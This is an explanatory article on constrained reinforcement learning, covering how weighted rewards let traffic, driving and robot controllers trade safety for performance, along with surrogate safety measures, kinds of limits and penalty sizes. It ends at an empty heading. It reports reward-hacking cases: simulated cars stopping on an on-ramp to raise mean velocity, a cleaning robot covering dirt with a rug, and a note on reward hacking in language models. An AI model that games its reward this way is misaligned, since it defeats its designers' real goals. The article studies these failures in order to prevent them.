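# Constraints that stop reinforcement-learning controllers from trading safety for performance

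## How a reward lets a controller give up safety for performance

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest total of a numerical score. Engineers use it to train controllers, the programs that run a system step by step, such as those that set the lights at a junction, the speed of a car or the dose from an insulin pump. Most controllers have a task to perform well and some harm to avoid, and these two aims often conflict. Before training, someone has to express both as numbers, and how they do so largely determines how much safety the finished controller will give up for speed or throughput. Engineers have developed several kinds of constraint to limit this loss of safety, from a simple penalty to full constrained optimisation.

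### The parts of a reinforcement-learning problem

The *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as the length of each queue at a junction and which lights are showing. An *action* is one choice open to the controller, such as holding a green light for five more seconds. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions. It is usually a neural network, and for practical purposes it is the controller. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and the training program computes a *reward*, a single number, from a formula the designer wrote.

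Training aims at the total over time, so an action with a poor immediate reward can still be the right one. The usual total is the *discounted return*,

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a little below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value, and a harm that arrives late shrinks in the same proportion.

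Nobody knows the full return until the episode ends, so many methods train a second network, the *critic*, to predict it. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it does than that prediction. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, writes it as $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy, and $V(s)$ is the expected return from following the policy from $s$ onward. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more frequent and those with a negative advantage less frequent.

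The reward combines safety and performance into one number. If the penalty for a near miss is smaller than the reward for the time saved, the action that caused the near miss has a positive advantage, and training makes that action more common.

### The exchange rate in a weighted sum

The most common way to put two aims into one reward is to add them with a weight:

$$r = P - wC$$

In the reward $P - wC$, $P$ measures task performance and $C$ is a safety cost that rises as behaviour becomes less safe. A change in behaviour that raises performance by $\Delta P$ and safety cost by $\Delta C$ increases the reward whenever $\Delta P > w\,\Delta C$. The weight $w$ is therefore the performance gain that offsets one unit of safety cost, and any trade that gains more than this per unit increases the reward.

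Objective trading means improving one objective by making another worse because doing so increases the combined reward. This is correct behaviour under a weighted sum, so longer training or a larger network will, if anything, make the controller trade more thoroughly. Leaving safety out of the reward is the special case where the safety weight $w$ is 0.

In a hypothetical example, a controller at a road intersection can settle on one of three timing plans, which divide the green time differently. The designer scores each plan by the delay it saves per vehicle compared with fixed timing, and by its number of conflicts. Conflicts are near misses between road users, used as a proxy for crashes. The designer will accept at most 5 conflicts an hour.

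| Plan | Delay saved per vehicle | Conflicts per hour | Within the limit of 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 seconds | 2 | Yes |
| B | 6 seconds | 5 | Yes |
| C | 12 seconds | 10 | No |

The designer would choose plan B, the fastest of the acceptable plans. With a reward that counts only delay, the controller chooses plan C, which has twice the acceptable number of conflicts. Penalizing conflicts can change which plan earns the highest reward, but that plan may not be B. More fundamentally, a weighted sum does not represent the limit on conflicts. It penalizes the sixth conflict exactly as much as the third, although the designer considers the third tolerable and the sixth unacceptable.

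Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied 10 of them closely. For 9 of those, they could work out the total reward in two simple cases, one where the car stays parked and one where it drives normally but crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions give the drive that ends in a crash a higher total than staying parked.

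In a finer test, they asked how often a car could crash before leaving it parked had the higher expected reward. If a successful trip earns $S$ more than staying parked and a crash earns $K$ less, driving has the higher expected reward as long as the chance of a crash is below $S/(S+K)$. With $S = 10$ and a seemingly harsh $K = 90$, driving still has the higher expected reward even if the car crashes on almost one trip in ten. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving would have beaten staying parked for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. The figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, and one of the nine rewards came from work on a racing game, where real-world standards hardly apply, but neither caveat accounts for a gap of three orders of magnitude.

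Probably no one chose these trade-offs on purpose. Researchers behind eight publications told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and in all eight cases they had adjusted the terms by trial and error until the trained car behaved acceptably. That procedure tunes a reward to one learning algorithm and one length of training, without anyone deciding how heavily a collision should count.

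Some trades between safety and performance are acceptable, however. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward that counts both fuel and collisions. With sensible weights, saving fuel has a negligible effect on crashes, and giving up a little of one real goal for more of another can improve the overall outcome. The intersection's designer also accepts some trading, and prefers plan B even though it has more conflicts than plan A, but needs to prevent the controller from trading past the limit.

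### The cars that stopped on the ramp

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studies how increasingly capable policies behave when trained on the same flawed reward. One of its simulations is a highway with an on-ramp, where most cars follow a standard model of human driving and a learned policy sets the acceleration of the rest. The intended reward favors short commutes and gentle acceleration. The reward used in training, the *proxy*, replaces commute time with mean velocity. The two measures seem interchangeable because faster traffic normally shortens commutes.

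Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp and leave them there. Mean velocity rose because the cars already on the highway, which greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to brake for merging cars. Average commute time also rose because the people on the ramp were stuck. The change came abruptly at a certain network size, and tests on smaller networks would have given little warning of it. Pan and colleagues call such a jump a *phase transition*. Commute time is not a safety measure, so the experiment does not show a controller giving up safety, but the mechanism would be the same if the neglected quantity were near misses.

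The ramp was one of nine flawed proxies that they tried across traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Five led to a policy with low intended reward, four of them through a phase transition. Four of the nine had the right quantities with the wrong weights, and only one of these lowered the intended reward as networks grew. The other five measured the wrong quantity, or the right one in too few places, and four of these lowered it. Nine hand-made cases are too few to estimate a rate, and worse weights would presumably have done more harm. In the Atari game, underweighting smooth movement did lower the intended reward once training ran long enough.

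Later researchers have repeatedly studied the ramp. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) measured the size of the failure by the intended reward, where values closer to zero are better. A policy that imitates human driving scored −2.28 thousand. Training on the velocity proxy lowered the score to −57.38 thousand, about 25 times worse, while training on the intended reward gave −0.93 thousand.

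They also explain that the proxy looks sound beforehand because, in ordinary human driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. The link breaks only in situations that human drivers almost never create, such as stopping indefinitely on a ramp, and optimisation led the policy to them. Their remedy subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy visits situations that the human-like policy rarely visits. With this penalty, training on the same velocity proxy reached −1.15 thousand, better than the human-like policy and close to the best achievable. That figure comes from the best of several penalty strengths, as judged by the intended reward, which a designer who needs a proxy could not compute.

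Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, try to do without that knowledge. They train against the worst reward function consistent with an assumed degree of correlation with the proxy, and the resulting policies do better than those of Laidlaw and colleagues on that worst case. They also report that the proxy reward for traffic combines velocity, acceleration and headway (the gap between cars) with weights of 1, 1 and 0.1. The intended reward uses the same weights but has commute time in place of velocity, so the weights were not the problem.

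Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, learn a correction to the proxy reward from comparisons between pairs of drives, made by simulated judges rather than people. They trace many reward failures to designers who misjudge how small or multiple rewards add up over time. Designers can make the same mistake when weighing safety against performance, because a safety penalty that looks severe at a single step can be trivial next to a small performance reward that the controller collects at every step for an hour.

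### Trading and hacking

Pan's ramp and the intersection's plan C are different failures. At the intersection, the designer measures both delay and conflicts, and the reward formula shows how many more conflicts the controller will accept for a given reduction in delay. On the highway, the reward had no term for the time people spent on the ramp. Reward hacking here means raising the measured reward by changing a quantity that the reward does not measure. The intersection controller would also be hacking its reward if it lowered its conflict count by pushing turning traffic onto a side street with no detectors.

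The literature uses "reward hacking" more loosely. Laidlaw and colleagues apply the term whenever optimising a plausible proxy leaves the true reward lower than a baseline policy achieves, which can include cases where a weight was badly chosen. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines it similarly for language models, as training that shifts probability towards outputs that score well on the proxy and do worse on the true objective. Knox and colleagues object to the term because it appears to "unfairly blame the agent for correctly optimizing a flawed utility function". Their objection is fair, and it applies to trading as much as to hacking. The narrower sense is still worth keeping because the remedies differ. A designer can stop trading by changing a weight in the reward or limiting a quantity that is already available, but to stop hacking, the designer must first discover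 what the reward leaves out.

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built a five-by-five grid in which a simulated robot can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. A sensor counts the cells that look clean, including those where dirt is covered. A robot trained on the sensor alone scored 23 out of a possible 24 but delivered no dirt to the bin. Osei then added a safety cost of 1 for each piece of dirt that was covered, or picked up and still undelivered at the end, and subtracted twice that cost from the reward. The robot trained on the new reward covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces, with the same sensor score as before.

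The penalty worked because Osei knew exactly what the sensor missed. In this grid, the sensor's gain equals the dirt delivered plus the amount penalised, so that amount is the whole gap between the proxy and the real goal. Few real systems allow the gap to be measured so exactly. The demonstrations of genuine cleaning that made up half of every training batch also helped. In an earlier version that accidentally overwrote them, performance fell back towards that of the first robot.

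### The order of the remedies

A designer who wants plan B first chooses what counts as unsafe and how much of it to accept. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only move the difficulty from writing a good reward to writing good constraints. That is largely true, but a limit of "no more than 5 conflicts an hour" is far easier to state and defend than a figure for how many seconds of delay a near miss is worth.

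Most people then first try a penalty, an amount subtracted from the reward when safety cost occurs. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark of safety tasks for agents that act from camera images, tests four penalty sizes. Each produced a different balance between reward and cost, and lower cost always came with lower reward. Even extensive tuning could not make the method meet a safety budget fixed in advance.

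A reward gate withholds the performance reward when the controller does not meet the safety limit. *Safety Modulation* (2025) multiplies the reward by a factor that is 1 when the predicted safety cost is zero, falls to 0 at the limit, and turns sharply negative past it. Constrained optimisation states the limit as a condition separate from the reward, and training adjusts the penalty for breaking it until the condition holds. Where the designer can specify a dangerous action, such as giving a green light to two crossing streams of traffic, an action mask removes it before the controller chooses.

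After any of these, the designer still has to test the finished controller and record delay and conflicts separately, because plans that differ in both can earn the same reward, as plans A and C do when the penalty is one second per conflict.

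## Choosing the safety measure and the limit

Before training, the designer has to choose a safety measure and a limit on it. At the road intersection, the measure is the number of conflicts, or near misses, and the limit is 5 an hour. Neither choice is obvious, because the harm people care about is crashes, not near misses, and the limit could apply to the hourly average, to every hour or to nearly every hour.

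### Crashes and their stand-ins

Crashes are too rare to train on. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008) considers a group of junctions without signals that average 4 crashes a year each. Even if every junction had the same underlying rate, most of their three-year counts would fall between 5 and 19. Estimating one junction's rate to within about 20% would take 100 crashes, or 25 years of records. A new controller could raise the crash rate by a third for years before the records showed it.

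Designers therefore use surrogate safety measures, which are frequent events that have some of the same causes as crashes. *Time to collision* is the time left before two road users hit each other if neither changes speed or direction. A car 20 metres behind another and travelling 10 metres per second faster has a time to collision of 2 seconds. *HERMES* (2026), which presents a model for predicting conflicts, notes that road users at urban intersections often break the assumption of constant speed and direction because they turn, yield and brake.

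*Post-encroachment time* is the interval between one road user leaving the spot where two paths cross and the other arriving there. Measuring it requires no assumption about what either would have done next. *PRISA* (2026), which describes a system that monitors intersections with roadside laser sensors, recommends time to collision for rear-end encounters and post-encroachment time for crossing ones.

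Both measures give a time, so counting conflicts requires a threshold. *Conflict-Based Models for Real-Time Crash Risk Assessment* (Jackai, Tezong Feudjio and colleagues, 2026) describes studies with time-to-collision thresholds between 0.5 and 3 seconds. *Preemptive crash risk reduction through a real-time cost-based safety prediction model (RECOSAM)* (Chan, Nassir and colleagues, 2025) uses 5 seconds. A limit such as 5 conflicts an hour is therefore hard to interpret unless the designer also states the threshold.

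*Hard braking* is deceleration above a set value, and cars can record it themselves. *Rule breaches*, such as speeding or running a red light, are easy to count, but how closely they are linked to harm depends on the rule. For speed, Chan and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the risk of death in a crash rises with the fourth power of the change in velocity on impact, so doubling that change multiplies the risk by 16. A signal controller's own rules for green time need no limit of this kind, because the designer can forbid breaches.

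### How well the stand-ins track crashes

Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, matched hard braking recorded through Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Road segments with more hard braking had more crashes, even after the researchers adjusted for road type, ramps and lanes. The coefficient for this link was 0.23 in Virginia but only 0.02 in California, so the same reduction in braking predicts a much smaller reduction in crashes there. Where drivers brake at a junction also matters. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) describes a comparison at eight signalised intersections in which rear-end crashes were associated with hard braking more than 400 feet before the stop line.

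The evidence for simulated near misses is weaker. A summary of the Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)* reports a test that compared simulated conflicts with crashes from insurance claims at 83 urban intersections with signals. Conflicts accounted for 41% of the variation in crashes, while models based on traffic volume alone accounted for 68%. This comparison puts conflicts at a slight disadvantage because the simulation covered only the morning peak. A signal controller has little influence on how many people drive through a junction, so its designer needs a measure of the risk that volume does not explain, which this test did not isolate. The simulation also produced too few crossing conflicts, such as left-turning cars meeting oncoming traffic, which signals exist largely to prevent.

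The choice of simulated drivers can determine whether the count is meaningful. Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, simulated five intersections in Leeds with two driver models. One was a rule-based model with default settings in SUMO, a common simulator for signal-control research, and the other had learned from recorded human driving. They then estimated how often crashes would occur by extrapolating from the closest near misses to a gap of zero. Conflicts from the learned model gave crash predictions in line with the real records, while those from the rule-based model allowed no meaningful prediction, presumably because nobody had calibrated it to these sites. Counting the learned model's simulated crashes did not work as a way to predict real ones either. The learned model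 was also slow, taking about ten hours to run one simulated hour, and reinforcement learning usually needs many simulated hours.

All these studies compare places, and none changes the signal control at a junction to check whether crashes fall along with the stand-in. This is a concern because, in Laidlaw and colleagues' work on the highway ramp, a correlation that held in ordinary driving broke down once a controller optimised against it. A stand-in is probably safer as a limit than as something to minimise, since a controller that has met the limit gains nothing by reducing the measure further, though it can still learn to meet the limit in a way that sacrifices little performance.

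### Five kinds of limit

Suppose plan B's average of 5 conflicts an hour comes from ten typical hours with 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 15 conflicts. In the table, $c_t$ is the safety cost in step $t$, and each step is one hour. $E$ is the average over possible runs, and $E_0$ is the same average under the present controller.

| Kind of limit | Formula | Example | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | $E[\sum_t c_t] \le D$ | Average of at most 50 in ten hours | Passes, with 50 |
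| Bound at every step | $c_t \le d$ for every $t$ | At most 5 in any hour | Fails in two hours |
| Probability of violation | $\Pr(c_t > d) \le \delta$ | More than 5 in at most 10% of hours | Fails, with 20% |
| Conditional value at risk | $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(c_t) \le k$ | Worst 20% of hours average at most 8 | Fails, with 10.5 |
| No worse than the present controller | $E[\sum_t c_t] \le E_0[\sum_t c_t]$ | Present average is 6 an hour | Passes, with 5 |

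**Expected total cost** is one of the most popular forms of constraint, according to Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The total has the same structure as the return, so a critic can learn to predict it in the same way. The constraint limits only the average, so quiet hours can offset the hour with 15 conflicts, and a controller can even alternate between a safe plan and an unsafe one. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, object that such a limit covers only the cost expected at the start of a run, so a controller can meet it and still reach a situation where the expected remaining cost is dangerously high. They instead limit the expected remaining cost after every history that can occur.

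**A bound at every step** prevents good hours from offsetting bad ones, so it suits harms that nobody would accept even once. Wachi and colleagues note that such strict limits usually lower the reward. They are also hard to meet exactly. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that their method keeps a controller safe at all times in problems with finitely many states, but they report near-zero rather than zero violations with neural networks.

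*Saute RL* (2022) limits the total cost of every run instead of the average across runs. The controller receives its remaining budget as an input. With a budget of 50 conflicts for ten hours, a controller that has used 40 can switch to a more cautious plan to stay within the remaining 10.

**Probability of violation.** This limit controls how often breaches happen but ignores their size, so the hours with 6 and 15 conflicts count equally. The probability also depends on the period it covers. If each hour independently has a 1% chance of a breach, the chance of at least one in 100 hours is 63%. Wachi and colleagues define the probability over a whole run, as the chance of ever entering an unsafe state.

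*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to enforce the whole-run version with an ordinary summed cost. In a run of $T+1$ steps, each unsafe step costs $1-\delta/(T+1)$ and each safe step costs $-\delta/(T+1)$, so the total is the number of unsafe steps minus $\delta$. Keeping the expected total at or below zero therefore keeps the expected number of unsafe steps at or below $\delta$. The chance of at least one unsafe step is no higher than that expected number, so it is also at most $\delta$. With discounting, the guarantee holds only approximately.

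Any controller that meets the summed limit also meets the probability limit, but the reverse isn't true. For example, a controller that becomes unsafe in 4% of runs and stays unsafe for ten steps each time has an expected 0.4 unsafe steps per run. It meets a 5% probability limit but far exceeds the summed limit of 0.05.

**Conditional value at risk** is the average cost in the worst share $\alpha$ of cases. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) recommends it for controlling rare but severe outcomes. The worst 20% of plan B's hours are those with 6 and 15 conflicts, so the value is $(6+15)/2 = 10.5$. If the worst hour had 25 conflicts instead of 15, the value would rise to 15.5, but the probability of violation would stay at 20%. A limit on this average still permits a bad hour if the rest of the tail is mild enough. The measure also needs a lot of data, because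 with $\alpha$ at 1%, a hundred hours of simulation supply only one relevant hour.

**No worse than the present controller.** This limit is easy to explain to the public, but it permits everything the present controller does badly, and it depends on measuring that controller fairly. Agencies tend to pick junctions with bad crash records for improvement, and some of those records are due to chance. In the Federal Highway Administration's example of 84 junctions that each have a true rate of 4 crashes a year, about 8 would average 5.3 or more over three years by chance. If the baseline were 5.3, a new controller could raise the true rate by about a third and still pass.

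### Replacing a worst-moment limit with a sum

The form of the limit also affects whether training works. Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, trained simulated robots to reach goals while staying out of forbidden areas. They gave each step a safety margin $g_t$, positive when the robot is safe and negative when it is not, and constrained the lowest margin in the run:

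$$E[\min_t g_t] > 0$$

The critic then only has to classify the worst moment ahead as safe or unsafe. To predict a sum, it must estimate the total violation over a long future, which is noisier and slower to learn.

In an ablation, a test that removes or replaces one part of a method, they used a limit on the discounted sum of violation costs instead. They tried limits of 0, 10, 40 and 60 and kept the best. The reward is the number of steps, out of 1,000, that the robot spends near its final goal, and a run succeeds only if it satisfies the whole task, including the safety rules. On the tasks with safety rules, the mean reward fell from 545.8 to 8.0 and the success rate from 75.4% to 4.6%.

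The gap is very large even though results varied widely between runs, but the form of the limit may not explain all of it. A reward of 8 means that the robots hardly ever stayed at the goal, so performance collapsed as well as safety. The substitution also changed what the critic learned from. The original margin measures how close the robot is to danger, whereas the summed version registers only violations, so the critic no longer received a signal that danger was near. The result is still a good reason to avoid a sum when a single violation counts as failure.

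### How bad choices show up

A stand-in measure sometimes improves without any reduction in harm. In Chan and colleagues' simulations of a Melbourne intersection, measured risk rose with the length of the signal stage and fell with the waiting time before it, because most conflicts came from cars following one another in stop-and-go traffic. They point out that keeping vehicles stationary would therefore reduce the measured risk. A controller could meet a tight limit by holding all vehicles at a red light, but real drivers who have waited too long may take risks that simulated drivers never take.

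The number of conflicts can also fall while the remaining ones become more severe. When the Federal Highway Administration compared 11 pairs of road designs, one design often had more conflicts while the other had more severe ones. Under the fourth-power rule, if the number of conflicts halves but the change in velocity rises by a fifth, the expected number of deaths stays about the same, provided each conflict is still as likely to become a crash.

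Chan and colleagues weight each conflict by severity and by an assumed crash probability of $e^{-\mathrm{TTC}/0.5}$, where TTC is the time to collision in seconds. The assumed probability is 37% at 0.5 seconds and 5% at 1.5 seconds. These values are useful as relative weights but hard to believe as probabilities, because the Federal Highway Administration found about 20,000 simulated conflicts for every crash.

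A safety measure that improves whenever performance improves cannot stop a controller from trading safety for performance. *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning Model for Adaptive Traffic Signal Optimization in Work Zone* (2026) includes merging conflicts, queue spillback and stop-and-go driving in the reward. Its abstract reports 24.6% to 37.3% more throughput and a 45.8% shorter spillback, but does not report any change in conflicts or crashes. Shorter queues may well make a work zone safer, but a controller built for throughput alone would also shorten them.

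Other limits are impossible to meet. If the designer allowed only 1 conflict an hour, training could not find an acceptable plan, because even plan A has 2. Sometimes the controller has too little information to earn a reward within the limit. In an example from Gan and Mandal, two starting points lead to the same state, where one action earns a reward and incurs a cost. The limit allows that cost after one start and forbids it after the other. A controller that sees only the current state can never take the action, so it earns nothing, while one that remembers where it started can take it half the time.

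The opposite mistake is to set a limit so loose that it never binds, which leaves the constrained controller behaving exactly like an unconstrained one. Discounting makes this mistake easy. Suppose the intersection controller acts every five seconds, or 720 times an hour, with a discount factor of 0.99. Plan C's 10 conflicts an hour come to 0.0139 per step, and their discounted total is $0.0139/(1-0.99) = 1.39$. A designer who wants at most 5 conflicts an hour and enters 5 as the limit on this total has permitted 36 an hour. The correct limit is 0.69.

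### A checklist for setting the number

1. Name the harm, then choose a stand-in that matches how it happens. Write down the threshold and the driver model along with the number.
2. Measure the present controller on the same simulated traffic that the new one will face, with enough repetitions to give a stable figure. Chan and colleagues ran each scenario 60 times to keep the error within 5%.
3. Train one controller to minimise safety cost alone and another to maximise performance alone. A useful limit lies between their safety costs, which are 2 and 10 conflicts an hour in the example.
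4. Decide whether a good hour may pay for a bad one. If it may not, do not use an average.
5. Convert the limit into the units that the training program uses, including the step length and the discount factor.
6. Decide whether the limit applies during training or only to the finished controller. This matters most when training takes place on real equipment.
7. Set the training limit somewhat below the real one, because the estimates are noisy.
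8. Keep a second safety measure out of training altogether, such as conflict severity, and check that it has not got worse.

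## Penalty terms: how large they must be and where they fail

Once the limit is set at 5 conflicts an hour, the designer can try to enforce it by penalizing every conflict. But with the three timing plans, no weighted sum produces the plan the designer wants.

### No weight makes plan B the best

Score each plan as the seconds of delay it saves minus $w$ times its conflicts per hour.

| Plan | Score | $w = 0.5$ | $w = 1$ | $w = 1.5$ |
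|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4 - 2w$ | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | $6 - 5w$ | 3.5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| C | $12 - 10w$ | 7 | 2 | −3 |

Plan C has the highest score for every $w$ below 1, and plan A has the highest for every $w$ above 1. A and C tie for the highest score at $w = 1$. Plan B never has the highest score, because it beats A only if $w$ is below 2/3 and beats C only if $w$ is above 1.2.

A graph with conflicts on the horizontal axis and seconds saved on the vertical axis shows why. The straight line from A to C passes through 7 seconds at 5 conflicts. B saves only 6 seconds, so it lies below the line. All points with the same weighted score lie on a line of slope $w$, and the best plan is the last one this line touches as it slides upwards. Whatever the slope, that plan is A or C. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) calls the policies that some weighting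 can reach the *convex hull*. B is outside it, even though neither A nor C beats B on both measures.

The same problem arises with a continuous range of options. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x$ staying below a limit between 0 and 1. If $\sin x$ is instead added to the objective with a weight below 1, the best $x$ is $\pi/2$, which ignores the limit. With a weight above 1, the best $x$ is 0, which gives up all the performance. No weight gives the right answer, which lies between the two. *A Homotopy Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) has a similar case in which a good compromise is the worst point of the weighted objective, so training would move away from it.

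A designer who tunes $w$ at the intersection will therefore see conflicts drop from 10 an hour to 2, and finer tuning won't help. Tuning takes a lot of computation even where a suitable weight exists. Ramirez and colleagues ran a test in which a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or less, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. They concede that a finer search might have found a weight that gave an average in between, but each weight tried requires a full training run.

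Randomising between plans is one way around the geometry. A controller that picks plan A with probability 5/8 and plan C with probability 3/8 averages 5 conflicts an hour and 7 seconds saved, which is better than plan B. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) calls this a *mixture policy*. Randomising fills in the dents in the set of achievable averages, and *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that weighted sums can then find every efficient compromise.

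That result is of limited use because the mixture has the highest score only at $w = 1$, where plan A, plan C and every mixture of the two score 2, so the reward does not favour the mixture that meets the limit. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) give an example in which the only penalty that makes the right policy optimal also makes every other policy optimal, including one that always fails. They conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow some risk. The mixture of plans A and C would also spend three-eighths of its time at 10 conflicts an hour, which a limit applied to each hour would forbid.

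### Charging only for the excess

Suppose the designer instead charges only for conflicts above the limit:

$$\text{score} = P - w\max(0,\, C - 5)$$

Plan A now scores 4, plan B scores 6 and plan C scores $12 - 5w$, so B has the highest score for every $w$ above 1.2. The first five conflicts carry no penalty, so increasing $w$ no longer pushes the controller towards A. The designer doesn't need to find the exact weight, only one that is certainly larger than the gain from an excess conflict. Ramirez and colleagues exempt such penalties from their criticism because the penalties apply only to the violation, not to the whole safety cost.

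The calculation above compares each plan's long-run average with the limit of 5, but a training program usually computes rewards for individual steps or runs. In the ten hours used earlier for plan B, there were 6 conflicts in one hour, 15 in another and no more than 5 in the rest. If the program penalizes each hour separately, B has 11 excess conflicts in ten hours, and its score is $6 - 1.1w$. Assume that plan A never exceeds 5 and plan C has exactly 10 every hour. B then scores highest only for $w$ between about 1.54 and 1.82, and above that the controller chooses A. That is the right choice only if the designer meant the limit to apply to every hour rather than to the average.

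An hourly penalty also requires the controller to have as an input the number of conflicts that have already occurred in the hour. Without that count, it cannot distinguish the fifth conflict from the sixth, although only the sixth is penalized.

### How large is large enough

For some harms the limit is zero: a robot must not fall over, and a car must not hit a pedestrian. The penalty then has to be so large that no amount of performance can repay it. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, work out a sufficient size. They treat an unsafe state as permanent, so that a controller that enters one receives $-C$ at every step from then on. (Here $C$ is the penalty, not the safety cost.) The best policy never takes an unsafe action if

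$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest performance rewards available in one step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $H^*$ is the largest number of steps that can pass between failure becoming unavoidable and failure happening. A car that is too close to a pedestrian to stop has not yet hit anyone, but no action will prevent it. Thomas and colleagues call such a state *irrecoverable*, and count any action that leads to one as unsafe.

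The proof compares the best that can follow an unsafe action with the worst that can follow a safe one. At best, the unsafe action earns $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps and then $-C$ for ever, with a discounted total of

$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H^*}) - C\gamma^{H^*}}{1-\gamma}$$

After the safe action, the controller can stay safe indefinitely and earn at least $r_{\min}$ at every step, for a total of at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. Requiring the first total to be smaller than the second and solving for $C$ gives the bound.

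For rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H^* = 10$, the bound on the penalty is $1/0.904 - 1$, or about 0.106 per step forever. A single penalty of about 10.6 at the moment of failure has the same effect. Ten steps at full reward are worth 9.56 after discounting, and so is a penalty of 10.6 that arrives ten steps later. The definition of $H^*$, read strictly, starts the count one step after the unsafe action, which raises the figures to 0.117 and 11.7, but any sensible margin covers the difference.

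The bound is small here only because failure follows quickly. With $H^* = 100$, the single penalty rises to about 173, and with $H^* = 500$, to about 15,100. Massiani and colleagues prove a similar result, in which the sufficient penalty also grows exponentially with the time to failure.

They also show how much the required penalty depends on the rest of the reward, using a simulated satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When the reward was 1 at the target orbit and 0 elsewhere, any penalty above zero was enough. When they gave a reward of 1 for being near the right distance at any speed, the satellite could collect reward in states where failure was already unavoidable, and the penalty had to be 111. A different reward, which penalized high speed and thrust, required a penalty of 136 because it made some safe states unattractive.

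Thomas and colleagues tested their penalty on four simulated walking and running robots, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a look-ahead of 10 steps. A learned model of the robot's movements let the training program foresee many falls. Compared with safety methods that had no such model, theirs earned similar or better returns with a fraction of the falls. The robots still fell sometimes because the guarantee covers the best policy, not the attempts made while learning it.

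### Which assumptions real controllers break

The bound assumes that each action has only one possible result. At an intersection, the same green light may or may not produce a near miss, depending on the drivers. Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to random outcomes, in which a safe action has a chance of eventual failure below $p$ and an unsafe one fails within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. The extension requires $q\gamma^H > p$. They also remark that $q$ cannot exceed $p$. If so, the requirement can never hold, because $\gamma^H$ is below 1. The extension would need a clear gap between safe and risky actions, which traffic does not have.

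*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) handles randomness differently. It sets the penalty to the range of the rewards multiplied by the longest expected run and divided by *controllability*, which measures how much the choice of policy changes the chance of ending safely. With rewards between 0 and 1 and runs of 100 steps, the penalty is 100 if actions fully determine the outcome and 1,000 if they change the chance by only 0.1. A penalty of this size makes the controller minimise the probability of harm, however much performance it loses. At the intersection, it would choose plan A or an even slower plan.

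Both bounds also assume that a run ends when harm occurs. In practice, traffic continues after a near miss, and the controller can keep earning reward. Massiani and colleagues note that a larger penalty can compensate for this. But a signal controller also has no completely safe option, since even plan A has 2 conflicts an hour, and a larger penalty cannot fix that. In such cases, they expect penalties to reduce performance and recommend a limit on risk instead.

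The last assumption is that training finds the best policy. Neural networks only approximate it, and changing a network's predictions for dangerous states also changes its predictions for safe ones. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety under such approximation. Many popular algorithms also add a bonus for varied behaviour, which leaves every action some chance of being chosen. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves that, with this bonus, a large enough penalty can bring the risk below any chosen level, but not to zero.

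The formula is therefore best used to find a starting value. It shows which quantities matter, and a designer whose penalty is a hundred times smaller than the formula's value has good reason to worry that it is too small.

### Several grades of harm

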